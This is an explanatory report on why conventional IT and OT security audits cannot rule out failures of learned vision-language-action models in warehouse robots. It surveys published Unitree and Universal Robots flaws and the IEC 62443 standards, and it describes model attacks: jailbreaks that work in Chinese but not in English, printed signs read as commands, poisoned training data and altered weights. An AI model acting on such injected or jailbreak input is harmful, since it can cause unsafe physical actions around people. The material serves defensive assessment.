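# Why IT and OT security audits miss the failures of learned models in robots

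## How a robot controlled by a learned model works

Most industrial robots repeat motions that an engineer programmed. A newer kind gets its motions from a model trained on data, and it can handle objects and requests that nobody programmed it to handle. Companies have begun to use these robots in warehouses and factories. The security audits of these robots come from two older fields, information technology and operational technology, which developed around software that people write line by line.

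Information technology (IT) means computers and networks that store, process and transmit data, such as office laptops, web shops and payroll databases. Operational technology (OT) means programmable systems that monitor or control physical equipment and processes. NIST, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists industrial control systems, building automation and transport systems as examples in its 2023 guide to OT security. The basic unit of OT is the control loop. A sensor measures a physical property, such as the temperature of a tank, and sends the measurement to a controller. The controller uses a fixed algorithm to compute a command from the measurement and a set point (the target value). An actuator, such as a valve or a motor, carries out the command, the temperature changes, and the sensor measures again. Engineers often nest these loops, so that one loop supplies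 the set point for another.

People protect IT and OT differently because failures in each have different consequences. In IT, according to NIST, the confidentiality and integrity of data come first, a restart is usually acceptable, and components last three to five years. In OT, human safety comes first and the physical process second, operators plan outages days or weeks ahead, and equipment often stays in service for 10 to 15 years. OT has become more like IT as vendors have replaced proprietary links with Ethernet and internet protocols. In a modern robot, the motor control is OT, while the user accounts, network connection and cloud software are IT.

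An embodied AI system is a machine that senses and acts in the physical world under the control of a trained model. *Embodied AI* (Perlo, Robey et al., 2025) describes the field as the overlap between classical robots, which have bodies but little autonomy, and AI agents, which have autonomy but usually no body. It also acknowledges that the term is partly a marketing device. *From bits to atoms* (Feng, Zhang et al., 2026) draws a more practical boundary, reserving the term for systems with learned intelligence in the loop between sensing and acting. This excludes robots that replay a fixed program or that a person controls remotely. Of two robot arms with the same make and firmware, one may therefore be an embodied AI system and the other not.

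### An example robot

One example is a warehouse robot that packs customer orders. It has one arm with a gripper, and three cameras mounted above the storage bin, above the shipping box and on the wrist. The warehouse operator bought the arm from a robot maker and the model that controls it from a separate supplier. That model is a vision-language-action model (VLA), which takes camera images and a written or spoken instruction and outputs robot actions. A motion controller drives the motors. A separate, simpler safety controller can limit or stop the arm regardless of what the VLA outputs. Cloud software called a fleet manager assigns orders to the robot, collects its recordings and sends it updates.

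The robot is invented, but similar machines are already at work. Nomagic (2026), a Warsaw company that automates warehouses, announced in May 2026 that the Swiss retailer Brack.Alltron was extending its use of VLAs in live picking and packing, including autonomous shifts at night and on Sundays. *Nomagic puts an AI brain into live warehouse robots* (Constantin, 2026) reports the company's claim that its VLA roughly halved how often a robot's own errors required human help. Robot makers also use models from other firms. The Decoder's *Agile Robots and Google Deepmind team up to bring AI-powered robots* describes a Munich manufacturer that is putting Google DeepMind's robot models into its hardware, with a plan to use operating data to improve the models.

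### One command, from order to movement

Suppose a customer has ordered a blue bottle. Ordinary code in the fleet manager looks up the order, inserts the product name into a template and sends the robot the text "Put the blue bottle in the box."

The robot's three cameras each capture an image, and sensors in its joints measure the angle of every joint and the position of the gripper. Drivers and middleware (the software that carries messages between a robot's programs) deliver the images and measurements to the computer that runs the VLA.

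The next step is perception, which means working out from the pixels which objects are present and where they are. Some robots use a separate perception model. *Physical AI* (Gao, Gautam and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a pipeline in which one model draws a rectangle around the object that matches a phrase and another refines the rectangle into an exact outline. An engineer can look at the outline and see whether it surrounds the right bottle. In a VLA, a component called the vision encoder converts each image into lists of numbers, which go directly into the rest of the model. The VLA need not produce a list of recognised objects for an engineer to check.

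Longer requests may call for a planner, a language or vision-language model that breaks a request into steps for other software to carry out. "Clear the returns table" might become a dozen separate picks. SayCan, an early system that Gao and colleagues cite, used a language model to choose among skills the robot already had. Later models, such as Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 1.5, write out subtasks or reasoning as text before producing movements. The example robot has no planner because the fleet manager sends it one item at a time.

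The VLA now computes a short series of movement commands, called an action chunk. Each command specifies how far the gripper should move and turn, and whether it should open or close. The motion controller converts the commands into signals for the individual motors and corrects each motor many times a second using feedback from the joints. This is a conventional OT control loop, except that the set points come from a learned model instead of an engineer or a hand-written program. If the VLA outputs commands that move the gripper toward the wrong object, a working motion controller will execute them accurately.

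After the robot executes some or all of the chunk, the cameras capture new images and the cycle starts again. If the motion controller uses 50 commands a second and the robot executes 25 of them before the VLA receives new images, the arm moves for half a second using an old view of the bin. According to Gao and colleagues, longer chunks give smoother, better coordinated movement and need less computing, but they rely on observations that become increasingly out of date.

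Feng and colleagues sort the parts of such a robot into four layers: the physical layer of sensors and motors, the system layer of operating systems and middleware, the algorithm layer of perception and decisions, and the cloud and data layer. The VLA belongs to the algorithm layer, but it receives images from the physical layer and updates from the cloud.

### The learned policy

Engineers call the function that chooses the robot's actions a policy. A learned policy is a trained function that turns observations and an instruction into robot actions, and the usual notation for it is

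π(a | o, l)

The expression is the probability of action *a*, given observation *o* and instruction *l*. In *A1* (2026), which presents an open-source VLA, the observation is the images from all cameras plus the robot's joint angles and gripper pose. For the example robot, *o* is therefore three images and a short list of joint measurements, and *l* is the sentence about the blue bottle.

The function gives probabilities because a task often has several good solutions. If two identical blue bottles lie in the bin, one on the left and one on the right, the robot can correctly reach for either. A model that could output only one action might average the two movements and close the gripper on the empty space between the bottles. A probability distribution can instead assign high probability to the left and right and low probability to the middle, and the software then draws one action from it.

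*OpenVLA* (2024), which describes an older model whose developers published its weights and training code, shows how a language model can output movements at all. Its action is a list of seven numbers: three for the change in the gripper's position, three for the change in its rotation and one for opening or closing. The software divides the usual range of each number into 256 equal bins and gives each bin its own token, the unit of text that a language model predicts. If the usual range for sideways movement were 51.2 millimetres, each bin would cover 0.2 millimetres. The model predicts the seven tokens one after another, and the probability of the whole action is the product of seven steps:

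π(a | o, l) = p(a₁ | o, l) × p(a₂ | a₁, o, l) × … × p(a₇ | a₁, …, a₆, o, l)

Predicting actions one token at a time is slow. *OpenVLA* ran at about six actions a second on a single graphics card. Many newer VLAs use flow matching, in which a part of the model called the action head starts from random numbers and adjusts them in a few steps until they form a complete chunk of movements. *Task adaptation of Vision-Language-Action model* (2025), the write-up of a winning competition entry, credits this method with control at up to 50 commands a second in π0, a VLA from the company Physical Intelligence. *ScaleVLA* (2026), which enlarges a VLA to 552 billion parameters, needs only four steps. Because the calculation starts from random numbers, the same images and instruction can produce somewhat different movements from one run to the next, unless the developer fixes the starting numbers.

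### How training sets the weights

The policy's behaviour depends on its weights, the numbers set by training. (Engineers sometimes separate "weights" from "biases", but "weights" here covers both.) In the notation π_θ(a | o, l), the subscript θ stands for the full set of weights.

Training begins with demonstrations. A person steers a robot through a task while a computer records the images, the instruction and the movements. The developer then feeds a recorded observation and instruction to the model and compares the model's output with what the demonstrator did. For a model that predicts tokens, the measure of error is

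L(θ) = −average of log π_θ(a* | o, l)

where *a** is the demonstrated action. If the model gave the correct token a probability of one half, the loss for that token is about 0.7; at a probability of one in a hundred it is about 4.6. As Construction Physics' *Understanding the AI That Drives Robots* explains, the training program then nudges the weights in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats the step with further examples.

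A VLA that uses flow matching learns from the same demonstrations with a different loss. The training program mixes a demonstrated chunk *A* with random noise *ε*, in a proportion *τ* between 0 and 1, to obtain A_τ = (1 − τ)ε + τA. The model must then predict the direction that leads from the noise to the demonstration:

L(θ) = average of ‖ v_θ(A_τ, τ, o, l) − (A − ε) ‖²

Both formulas reward imitation and have no term for collisions, broken goods or people nearby, so any caution the policy learns from this training has to come from the demonstrations and the situations in which they were recorded.

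The scale is large even in older models. *OpenVLA* has 7 billion parameters, and its developers trained it on 970,000 demonstrations, with 27 passes through the data over 14 days on 64 processors. They also tried including another collection of robot recordings, but removed it for the final third of training because the model's accuracy on it stayed low. They conjecture that the collection may need a larger model or a larger share of the training mix.

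A VLA learns only partly from robot demonstrations. The name dates from July 2023, when Google took a model that already handled text and images, trained it to output robot movements as well, and called the result, RT-2, a vision-language-action model. Understanding AI's *How Google taught LLMs to control robots and started a robotics boom* recounts a test in which researchers told the robot to move a can of cola to Taylor Swift. The robot moved it to her photograph, although the model had learned about her from web pages and pictures and not from the robot data. *OpenVLA* is likewise built on two vision models and a language model from other developers, who released the weights but not the training data. In *ScaleVLA*, robot training changes only the action head, not the large model behind it. The supplier of the example robot's VLA may therefore be unable to say what data much of its own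 product was trained on.

Once training ends, the weights normally stay fixed while the robot works. New images change the robot's next action without changing the model, a distinction Gao and colleagues make. The weights change when somebody retrains the model and installs the result. This may happen often. Nomagic, for example, describes its platform as learning continuously from live operations.

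### What a hand-written program offers that weights do not

Suppose the warehouse operator requires the arm to lift an item clear of the bin wall before moving sideways. In a hand-written control program, an engineer would meet this requirement with a rule such as "if the gripper is less than 5 centimetres above the wall, set sideways speed to zero". A reviewer can find the rule, link it to the requirement, look up who last changed it, and test it at 4.9 and 5.1 centimetres. Large control programs contain errors too, and few people read all of one, but each rule is at a specific place in the code, and an engineer can trace the effects of changing it.

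The VLA may also lift items before moving them sideways, because the demonstrators did so. But it has no line that states this rule, and nobody can point to the weights that store the 5 centimetres, if any do. The program that runs the model is readable, but it mostly multiplies tables of numbers, adds other numbers and applies simple functions, such as replacing negative results with zero. The same program would run a model that always clears the wall or one that hits it.

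Operators accept this loss because no team can write a rule for every object a robot may have to grasp. A warehouse, for example, may stock millions of product variations. A learned model can act on an object that no programmer foresaw because it does not depend on hand-written rules, which is also why there is no rule to inspect.

The example robot therefore contains three kinds of material, which its parts hold in different proportions.

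| Part | Code | Configuration | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cameras and joint sensors | Firmware and drivers | Exposure, mounting position, calibration | None |
| VLA | Program that loads the weights and runs the calculation | Camera order, commands per chunk, scaling ranges for actions | Vision encoder, language model and action head |
| Motion controller | Control algorithm | Speed limits, joint limits, tuning values | None |
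| Safety controller | Safety program | Stop conditions and limits | None |
| Fleet manager | Order handling and update service | Instruction template, accounts, access rights, model version for each robot | None of its own; it stores and delivers the VLA's |

The scaling ranges resemble both configuration and weights. Developers compute them from the training data, and the robot's software uses them to convert the model's output back into millimetres and degrees. If an installer loads the ranges for a different arm, the same weights will produce movements of a different size.

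The camera images and the instruction are inputs, so they don't appear in any of the columns. The images change with every cycle. Even when the code, configuration and weights stay the same, the movement the VLA outputs still depends on the inputs and the random starting numbers.

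## What conventional audits test and what they find in robots

A conventional audit assesses the security of firmware, software, networks, access rights and industrial controllers. It does not test how a trained model behaves. On the packing robot, it covers the code and configuration of every part and treats the VLA's weights as a file to store, deliver and protect.

### The audit, step by step

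The auditor begins with an asset inventory, a list of every device, program and connection, with its version and owner. For the packing robot, the list includes the cameras, the joint sensors, the computer that runs the VLA, the two controllers and the fleet manager. It should also include anything the warehouse operator may have forgotten, such as a technician's laptop or a modem that the robot maker uses for remote support. The inventory lists the VLA by name, version and supplier, and perhaps with a hash, a short code computed from the contents of a file. If anyone alters the file, its hash changes.

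The auditor then checks how the operator has divided the assets into zones and conduits. A zone is a group of assets that need the same protection, and a conduit is a permitted communication path between zones. For example, the fleet manager needs to send orders and model updates to the VLA's computer, but it does not need to reach the safety controller. If a test message from the fleet manager reaches the safety controller, a firewall rule is wrong or missing.

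Access control concerns who can log in and what each account can do. The auditor checks whether a packer who is allowed to pause the arm can also raise its speed limit, and whether former employees' accounts still work. Programs need identities too. For example, the VLA's computer should accept updates only from the fleet manager, so it needs a way to verify their source.

In a configuration review, the auditor compares each device's settings with a secure baseline. Typical findings are default passwords, unencrypted connections, and debug ports left open after installation. On a robot, the review also covers the speed and joint limits in the motion controller, because an attacker who raised them could make the arm dangerous.

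A vulnerability scanner identifies the version of each program and looks it up in public lists of known flaws. The main list is Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures, in which every flaw has a number beginning with CVE. The Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS) rates severity from 0 to 10, using factors such as whether the attacker needs a password or physical access to the device. In an office, the scanner probes every machine. In OT, auditors often listen to existing traffic instead, or scan while the equipment is idle, because an unexpected message can crash an old controller.

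Software composition analysis identifies third-party components in the programs. One firmware image may contain hundreds of open-source libraries. The analysis lists them in a software bill of materials, which the operator can use to find every robot that uses a faulty library. It covers the library that loads the VLA's weights but has nothing to look up in the weights themselves, because they contain no libraries.

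Scanning and composition analysis find flaws that somebody has already reported, while fuzzing can find new ones. A fuzzing tool sends a program many malformed or random inputs and checks for crashes, freezes and memory errors. An auditor might send damaged image files to the camera driver, and the tool would save any file that crashed it. But if the VLA received an undamaged image and reached for a green bottle instead of the blue one, the tool would record nothing, because every program had run normally.

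In a penetration test, testers try to break in under agreed rules, often by combining several small flaws. A tester on the visitors' Wi-Fi might find a password in a configuration file, log in to the fleet manager with it and change the instruction sent to the robot. At a live site the rules usually forbid anything that could move the robot's arm near people, so testers work on a spare robot or stop once they have shown they could take control. The result depends heavily on the testers' skill and on how many days the customer has paid for.

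### The IEC 62443 standards

Auditors of industrial systems often measure what they find against IEC 62443, an international series of standards for OT security. The International Electrotechnical Commission publishes it, and the International Society of Automation develops much of it. The series has separate parts because several organisations share responsibility for one installation:

- Part 2-1 covers the security programme of the asset owner, here the warehouse operator.
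- Part 2-4 covers the companies that install and maintain the system.
- Part 3-2 describes how to assess risks and divide a system into zones and conduits.
- Part 3-3 sets technical requirements for a complete system.
- Part 4-1 covers the supplier's development process, including threat modelling, security testing and the handling of reported flaws.
- Part 4-2 sets technical requirements for individual components.

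The robot maker could therefore hold one certificate for its development process under part 4-1 and another for its motion controller under part 4-2. Neither would cover the packing station, which combines the maker's arm with another company's VLA and the operator's network. An auditor would assess the whole station against part 3-3.

Parts 3-3 and 4-2 group their technical requirements under seven headings, called foundational requirements. The table's right-hand column applies each one to the packing robot.

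| Foundational requirement | Meaning | What a clean report would certify |
|---|---|---|
| Identification and authentication control | People, devices and programs prove who they are | No default passwords remain, and the fleet manager and the VLA's computer verify each other |
| Use control | Each can do only what its role allows | A packer can pause the arm but cannot install a model |
| System integrity | Nobody can alter software, settings or messages unnoticed | The controllers reject unsigned firmware, and the VLA file matches the supplier's hash |
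| Data confidentiality | Outsiders cannot read sensitive data | The system encrypts camera recordings and passwords |
| Restricted data flow | Traffic follows approved conduits | Office computers cannot reach the motion controller |
| Timely response to events | The operator can detect and investigate a breach | Logs of logins, updates and changed settings reach somebody who reads them |
| Resource availability | Essential functions survive an attack or recover from it | A flood of network traffic does not disable the safety controller, and the backups work |

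Each security level sets how strict the requirements are and describes the attacker the system should withstand. Level 1 covers casual or accidental misuse. Level 2 assumes a deliberate attacker with simple methods, few resources and general skills. Level 3 assumes sophisticated methods, moderate resources and knowledge of industrial systems. Level 4 assumes the same methods and knowledge, with extensive resources and high motivation.

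The operator chooses a target level (SL-T) for each zone after a risk assessment. Suppliers state the capability level (SL-C) that their products can reach with the right settings, and the auditor determines the achieved level (SL-A) on site. A level can have a separate value for each of the seven foundational requirements. In the order of the table, the operator might set

SL-T = (2, 2, 3, 1, 2, 2, 2)

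and the auditor might find

SL-A = (2, 1, 3, 2, 2, 2, 2)

The zone falls short on use control, and the extra point for data confidentiality does not make up for it. All these numbers measure protection against attackers, not how often the arm picks up the right bottle. It is debatable, though, whether particular requirements, such as the one on input validation, extend to a learned model.

Besides the items in the table, a clean report on the packing robot would certify that the inventory was complete, that no installed component had a serious known flaw on the day of the scan, and that the penetration testers failed to take over a controller in the time they had. For the VLA, it would certify that the file was the one the supplier delivered, that only authorised people could replace it, and that the program running it had no known flaws. It would not show whether the VLA chooses the blue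 bottle when it has a clear view of the bin.

### Ten flaws in the Unitree Go2

A conventional audit would find flaws in most robots. In *Beyond Model Jailbreak*, published in December 2025, Huang, Li and colleagues examined the Unitree Go2, a four-legged robot that the Chinese company Unitree sells to universities, businesses and hobbyists. Their analysis covered the robot's Bluetooth set-up, phone app, cloud accounts and debug ports. They recorded wireless traffic, reconstructed the app's code, sent altered requests to the cloud service and probed the hardware, all standard methods in penetration testing. The paper does not refer to IEC 62443, but nine of the ten flaws they found fit easily under that standard's foundational requirements.

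| Flaw in the Go2 | Foundational requirement |
|---|---|
| Every copy of the app contains the same encryption key | Data confidentiality |
| The app opens every Bluetooth connection with the same predictable message | Identification and authentication |
| An eavesdropper who has the shared key can read the owner's Wi-Fi password | Data confidentiality |
| The app accepts any certificate as proof of a server's identity | Identification and authentication |
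| The robot's computer has a default password that the owner never has to change | Identification and authentication |
| The chat feature gives replies in Chinese that it refuses to give in English | No clear match |
| The owner's app forwards robot commands from any other app on the phone | Use control |
| A stranger can register an unclaimed robot to his own account | Identification and authentication |
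| An attacker can cancel the owner's registration | Use control |
| Anyone with a USB cable can copy and replace the firmware | System integrity |

Several of these flaws make others worse. Since the encryption key is the same for all Go2 robots, an attacker who extracts it once can use it against any of them. With the Wi-Fi password he can join the owner's network, and from there the default password gives him the robot's computer. At that point, Huang and colleagues write, he could disable the robot's safety subsystems or install software that survives a restart. (Their opening summary gives the fifth flaw as unsafe Wi-Fi settings, while their detailed account describes the default password.)

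The robot's chat feature refused inappropriate prompts in English, but equivalent prompts in Chinese produced insults and unfiltered role-play. The researchers infer that the two languages pass through different filters or different models. This flaw differs in kind from the others because no access check failed, since the chat feature is there for people to talk to.

### The same flaws in other robots

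Other researchers found related flaws in Unitree's robots before and after this study. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-35027* (2025), a record from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, describes a flaw in firmware shared by the Go2, another four-legged Unitree robot and two Unitree humanoids. An attacker within Bluetooth range could hide a command in the Wi-Fi settings, and the robot would run it as root, the account with unlimited rights. Laflamme's *From DDS Packets to Robot Shells* (February 2026) describes two more ways to run commands on the Go2, the first as root and without a password. He and another researcher had bought a robot together and worked on it for seven days.

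In August 2026 the same researcher disclosed two flaws in the G1 EDU, a Unitree humanoid. The first, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76639* (2026), combines an interface that requires no login, an encryption key that other programs on the robot can read, and a chat service that can save an uploaded file in the wrong folder. The chat service has an ordinary programming error in how it handles file names, and a developer can correct it without changing any model. Someone who knew only that the attack went through the chat service might mistake it for an attack on an AI model.

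The attack on the second G1 flaw starts over Bluetooth and ends in the code that sets up the robot's Wi-Fi, the same function that had failed in 2025. INCIBE's *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) classifies the flaw as missing authentication. According to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), Unitree's cloud service also gave a robot's secret key to any customer with a valid account, without checking that the customer owned the robot. In IEC 62443 terms, the service had authentication but lacked use control. The attack gave root access to the computer that controls the robot's walking.

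Unitree added the missing ownership check in July, before the disclosure. On 28 August The Hacker News could not confirm that any firmware version fixed the robot itself. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) later reported that Unitree had released new firmware on 1 September that supposedly blocks the attack, although the researcher had not verified this. The researcher also says an infected G1 could pass the attack to others nearby, but he tried this with only two robots in one room.

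Industrial arms have similar problems. Universal Robots' arms, which can work beside people, run on operating software called PolyScope. TechRadar's *Security of your network is essential to security of your robot* describes a flaw in PolyScope 5, CVE-2026-8153, with a severity of 9.8 out of 10. A network service passed text from outside to the operating system without removing special characters that the system treats as commands, so anyone who could reach the service could take over the controller without a password.

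PolyScope also illustrates what conventional audits can do. A version scan shows which arms still need the repaired release, 5.25.1. A configuration review shows whether the vulnerable service is on, and a check of zones and conduits shows whether an office computer can reach it. Universal Robots says its products are not meant to be directly accessible from the internet. When the flaw became public, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had received no report of an attack using it.

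IOActive's *From Skynet to AI Agents* (2026) covers three consumer products: a robot lawnmower, a powered exoskeleton and a window-cleaning robot. An AI agent, with human guidance, found 38 flaws in them, 16 of them critical. Every lawnmower contained the same login details for the maker's messaging service. Starting from one machine, the agent reached the service, listed 267 connected mowers and confirmed it could command any of them. The exoskeleton accepted motor commands over Bluetooth from anyone within 70 metres.

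In 2017, IOActive, a security firm, reported nearly 50 flaws in more than a dozen robots, including network services without logins and unsigned firmware. Nine years later, it found the same classes of flaw. The firm sells security assessments, so it has an interest in alarming findings, but its description of the flaws is specific. It also quotes the exoskeleton's maker as declining to accept vulnerability reports.

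### The Robotic Hacking Community database

Individual cases cannot show how common each kind of flaw is, but a database might. On 2 December 2026 the Robotic Hacking Community, a group linked to the hacker conference DEF CON, launched an open collection of published flaws in robots, drones and the AI software behind them. The group's first analysis, reported in Modern Robotics & A.I., used data up to 16 November and assessed 1,134 records. An attacker could exploit 897 of these flaws (79%) over a network or from nearby, for instance by Bluetooth. Only 8 required somebody to touch the hardware. The remaining 229 probably need access to the machine's own software, a separate category in CVSS.

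The group counted 255 records of flaws in robots alone. An attacker could exploit 167 of these flaws without a login or any action by the user. The group had confirmed evidence of a fix for 127 of the 255, just under half, compared with 90% for AI software. This figure is a minimum, because makers may have fixed some of the other 128 without announcing it. The group also judged that 81 of the flaws could seriously affect physical safety, but it presents this as its own analysis, not as a count of proven attacks.

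The numbers cover what people have looked for and published. In IEEE RAS's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots*, the robot security researcher Víctor Mayoral-Vilches says that his colleagues concentrate on Unitree mainly because its robots are affordable and easy to buy. An expensive industrial machine with few records may be secure, or nobody may have examined it. Mayoral-Vilches had earlier helped build a different collection, and *Introducing the Robot Vulnerability Database (RVD)* (Mayoral Vilches, Usategui San Juan and colleagues, 2019) already cautioned that general vulnerability databases gave thin and biased coverage of robots.

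Modern Robotics & A.I. gives no count of records about model behaviour. The "AI software" category is a poor substitute because it would include a library that crashes on a damaged model file, even if the model behaved correctly. A count of published records also would not show how often models fail, because people who see a robot pick up the wrong object seldom report it as a security vulnerability.

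The people behind the database do treat model behaviour as a security matter. Modern Robotics & A.I. says the security firm VicOne helped to build it. On CTFtime's *robotichackingcommunity* page, the group says that the researchers behind VicOne's laboratory, LAB R7, organise its hacking event. Under VicOne LAB R7's *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, the laboratory can issue CVE numbers for products including the perception and decision-making logic of AI systems that control physical behaviour. A wrong output from a learned policy could therefore, at least in principle, receive a CVE number.

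VicOne also ran a contest at DEF CON in 2026, using simulated robots. Its press release listed three attacks on models (prompt injection, poisoned policies and misleading images) and three other subjects, which were flaws in cloud services, robot communication and firmware. According to The Robot Report, 16 teams produced 25 successful solutions, and the only unsolved challenge involved cryptography and firmware. The results are little evidence about real robots, because the organisers had built every weakness for contestants to find. VicOne, which sells robot security, concluded that companies should assess the robot as a whole.

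### Whether ordinary flaws should come first

Huang and colleagues agree that the whole robot should be assessed, but they think attention has shifted too far towards the model. They say discussions of embodied AI security overwhelmingly concern jailbreaks (prompts that make a model ignore its safety rules) and similar attacks, while the "dominant risks" on the Go2 come from the infrastructure around the model.

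An attacker who controls the robot's computer can send commands directly to the motors, including ones the model would have refused, and may also be able to replace the model. Fixes for conventional security flaws are cheap and easy to check. After an owner changes a default password, a tester can confirm within a minute that the old one no longer works, whereas no test of similar length can establish that a language model will refuse every dangerous request. A shared key or password also puts every robot of the same type at risk, as happened with the lawnmowers. And if an AI agent can find such flaws with little specialist help, more people will be able to exploit them. An operator whose robot still has its default password should change it before paying for a study of the model.

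There is weaker evidence that these risks are dominant, because the ten flaws reflect where the researchers looked. Most of the methods they list are for testing apps, radio links, cloud services and ports. For the chat feature, they report only one kind of test, prompts in different languages, and don't say how many prompts they tried or what share succeeded. They also list physical tests of the cameras and other sensors, but they don't report how the robot performed in them, and none of the ten flaws concerns perception. Such a search would produce roughly this split of nine ordinary flaws and one model flaw even if the Go2's models had many more weaknesses.

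The model they tested also had a limited job, running the Go2's chat feature. They demonstrated only offensive talk, though they warn that a jailbreak could lead to unsafe movement in robots where conversation controls motion. In the packing robot, the VLA produces every movement command, and a wrong output goes straight to the motion controller. A ranking of risks based on a chat feature may not hold for a robot like this.

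The complaint that ordinary flaws are neglected applies to the academic papers that Huang and colleagues review, most of which study jailbreaks, misleading inputs or backdoors. It applies less well to security researchers, who published ordinary flaws in Unitree robots at least four times between September 2025 and August 2026, counting this study.

Even if Unitree repaired all nine flaws, the robot would still answer requests in Chinese that it refuses in English, and anyone within earshot could exploit this without a stolen key or password. Huang and colleagues call defences that concentrate on the model "insufficient", but they do not call them unnecessary. They recommend, among other things, consistent safeguards across languages and a separation between conversation and motor control.

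Their study is therefore a good argument for repairing ordinary flaws first, but it gives no reason to skip assessing the model afterwards. The order also matters for that assessment, because if a passer-by with a USB cable can replace the robot's software, last week's test results may no longer apply to the model running today.

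## What a model-level failure is and why a clean audit does not rule it out

A robot can still pack the wrong bottle after its operator has repaired every flaw the auditors found. If the cause is what the model has learned, this is a model-level failure, meaning a harmful or wrong output that can occur even when every component is authentic, authorised, patched and correctly configured. If a failure would not occur under those conditions, its cause is conventional, and a conventional audit has at least a chance of finding it.

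"Component" here means anything installed at the packing station, including the VLA's weights as the supplier released them. Passing the test is not enough, because a worn-out part can also be authentic and correctly configured. The wrong output must come from the model, not from damaged hardware. The table gives five reasons why the robot might put a green bottle in a box meant for a blue one.

| Cause | What happened | Repair |
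|---|---|---|
| Software vulnerability | A malformed message makes the camera driver deliver an old image | Patch the driver |
| Compromise | An intruder in the fleet manager changes "blue" to "green" | Remove the intruder, restore the instruction, close the way in |
| Misconfiguration | An installer swapped the bin camera and the box camera | Correct the setting |
| Hardware fault | A failing camera sensor distorts colours | Replace the camera |
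| Model-level failure | The VLA receives clear, current images and the right instruction, and moves towards the green bottle | Retrain the model, restrict its task or add an independent check |

If the robot kept its recordings, an investigator can separate most of these causes by replaying the event. She loads the supplier's original weights onto a clean computer, enters the recorded images, joint measurements and instruction, and checks which bottle the movement commands lead to. If the VLA starts from random numbers, she repeats this many times. If the recorded inputs are sound and the commands still often lead to the green bottle, the failure is in the model.

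### Hard cases

Suppose an intruder changes some of the weights on the robot's own computer. The model then outputs a wrong movement that the supplier's authentic weights would not have produced, so this is a compromise. A hash check will catch a changed file, but not a change made only in working memory after the file has loaded. *SoK* (Gong, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a review of 96 papers on robots with large pretrained models, sorts risks by the layer where they enter the system. Its model layer includes parameters and checkpoints (saved copies of the weights), so this attack would probably belong there. That scheme identifies which part needs protection, whereas the test used here is whether a conventional control could have protected it.

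Poisoned training data, by contrast, causes a model-level failure, because every installed component is authentic. An attacker slips bad examples into the data, and the supplier trains the VLA on them without noticing, then signs and delivers the file. "Component" here excludes the training data, which is not at the packing station, so the term covers only what an auditor on site can check.

A dazzled camera can reveal both a sensor limit and a model-level failure. If someone shines a lamp into the camera above the bin and the image turns almost white, no policy could find a blue bottle in it. That is a limit of the sensor. But if the VLA then drives the arm down into the bin when it could have kept still, that response comes from training and is a model-level failure. The demonstrations may never have included a white image.

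When a robot reads a printed sign as an order, the camera has worked correctly and the error comes afterwards. *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (Liu, Guo and colleagues, 2026), a survey published in August, separates the sign from the lamp for this reason. The lamp corrupts the raw signal, and the remedy is perception that withstands interference. The sign reaches the model intact, and the model wrongly treats its words as a command, which is a model-level failure. Access control doesn't help, because the person who put up the sign has no account and her words arrive inside an image that the VLA is supposed to receive.

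Suppose a supervisor, unlike the packers, can type instructions to the example robot and tells it to drop a heavy carton into a walkway. Whether obedience is a failure of the model depends on what the supplier promised. If the supplier claims that the VLA refuses dangerous requests, obeying is a wrong output. If the supplier makes no such claim and leaves refusals to other controls, the robot did what an authorised person told it to do, and the problem is misuse. The Go2's chat feature is easier to classify because it accepted in Chinese what it refused in English. Accepting a request does not by itself harm anyone, though. Liu and colleagues note that many requests a language model accepts are not carried out, because the robot lacks the skill or a collision limit stops it.

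The last case has no attacker. Two months after approval, the operator moves the shelves, and the bin is now in shadow. If the installers should have recalibrated the cameras but did not, the cause is misconfiguration. If they did recalibrate and the gripper still closes short of the bottle, this is a model-level failure caused by drift. It is still a model-level failure if the new layout is outside the robot's operating conditions, though the operator may then be responsible for it.

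Researchers disagree about whether such a case is a security matter. Liu and colleagues reserve "security" for deliberate attacks and would call an obstacle missed without an attack a safety failure, even though an attacker could cause the same collision. Gong and colleagues also include conditions that cause failures without an adversary. The definition used here does not depend on intent, because the operator needs to know how often the arm goes wrong for any reason.

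### The argument

The case against relying on a clean audit has three steps:

1. Auditors infer that a robot is secure from two findings: its controls work, and it has no known flaws.
2. A model-level failure can occur when both findings are true.
3. A clean audit therefore puts no upper limit on the likelihood of a model-level failure.

Two suppliers could sell VLAs that use the same file format and run on the same program, but one model might pick the wrong item once in 10,000 attempts and the other once in 20. At 1,000 picks a day, the first would make a mistake about every ten days and the second would make 50 a day. An auditor would still write the same report about both, because each file matches its supplier's hash, comes through an authorised update and has no published flaw.

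Bayes' rule expresses this more exactly. An operator who suspects that a model may be bad should revise the odds as follows:

odds after a clean report = odds before × P(clean report | bad model) / P(clean report | good model)

If good and bad models are equally likely to get a clean report, the fraction equals 1 and the odds do not change. An operator who thought there was a one-in-five chance that the model was bad should still think so. The fraction may be slightly below 1, since a supplier who is careful about passwords may also be careful about training data. But that is a guess about the supplier's character, which the auditor has not measured.

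If skilled testers spend two weeks attacking the fleet manager and fail, the operator has some reason to think it is hard to break into, even though no audit can prove that ordinary software is free of unknown flaws. But the failed attack provides no evidence about how often the arm reaches for the wrong bottle.

A clean audit does not rule out model-level failures, but this does not mean that they are common, and a robot that passes its audit may also have an excellent model. Measuring how often a model fails requires trials of the model itself. In experiments with misleading objects, signs and instructions, some models failed easily.

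### Objections

Penetration testers can examine anything the customer puts in scope, including the model, as the researchers did with the Go2's chat feature. An assessment that includes trials of the model is not a conventional audit as defined here, and there is little evidence on how often customers order such assessments.

The nearest evidence concerns what AI companies ask outsiders to report. *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025) examined the disclosure policies of 264 AI vendors and found that 36% had no channel for reporting flaws. The rest covered flaws in models less consistently than other flaws. This is only a hint that penetration tests of robots often leave out the model, because disclosure policies are not contracts for penetration tests and AI vendors do not necessarily make robots.

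Including the model in the audit's scope also does not, by itself, establish an upper limit on the model's failure rate. Penetration testers look for one way in. A tester who gets the arm to obey a sign has shown that the failure can happen, but not how often. If she tries ten signs without success, many other signs, positions and lighting conditions remain untested. Estimating the failure rate requires a different kind of test, with trials that represent the robot's actual work.

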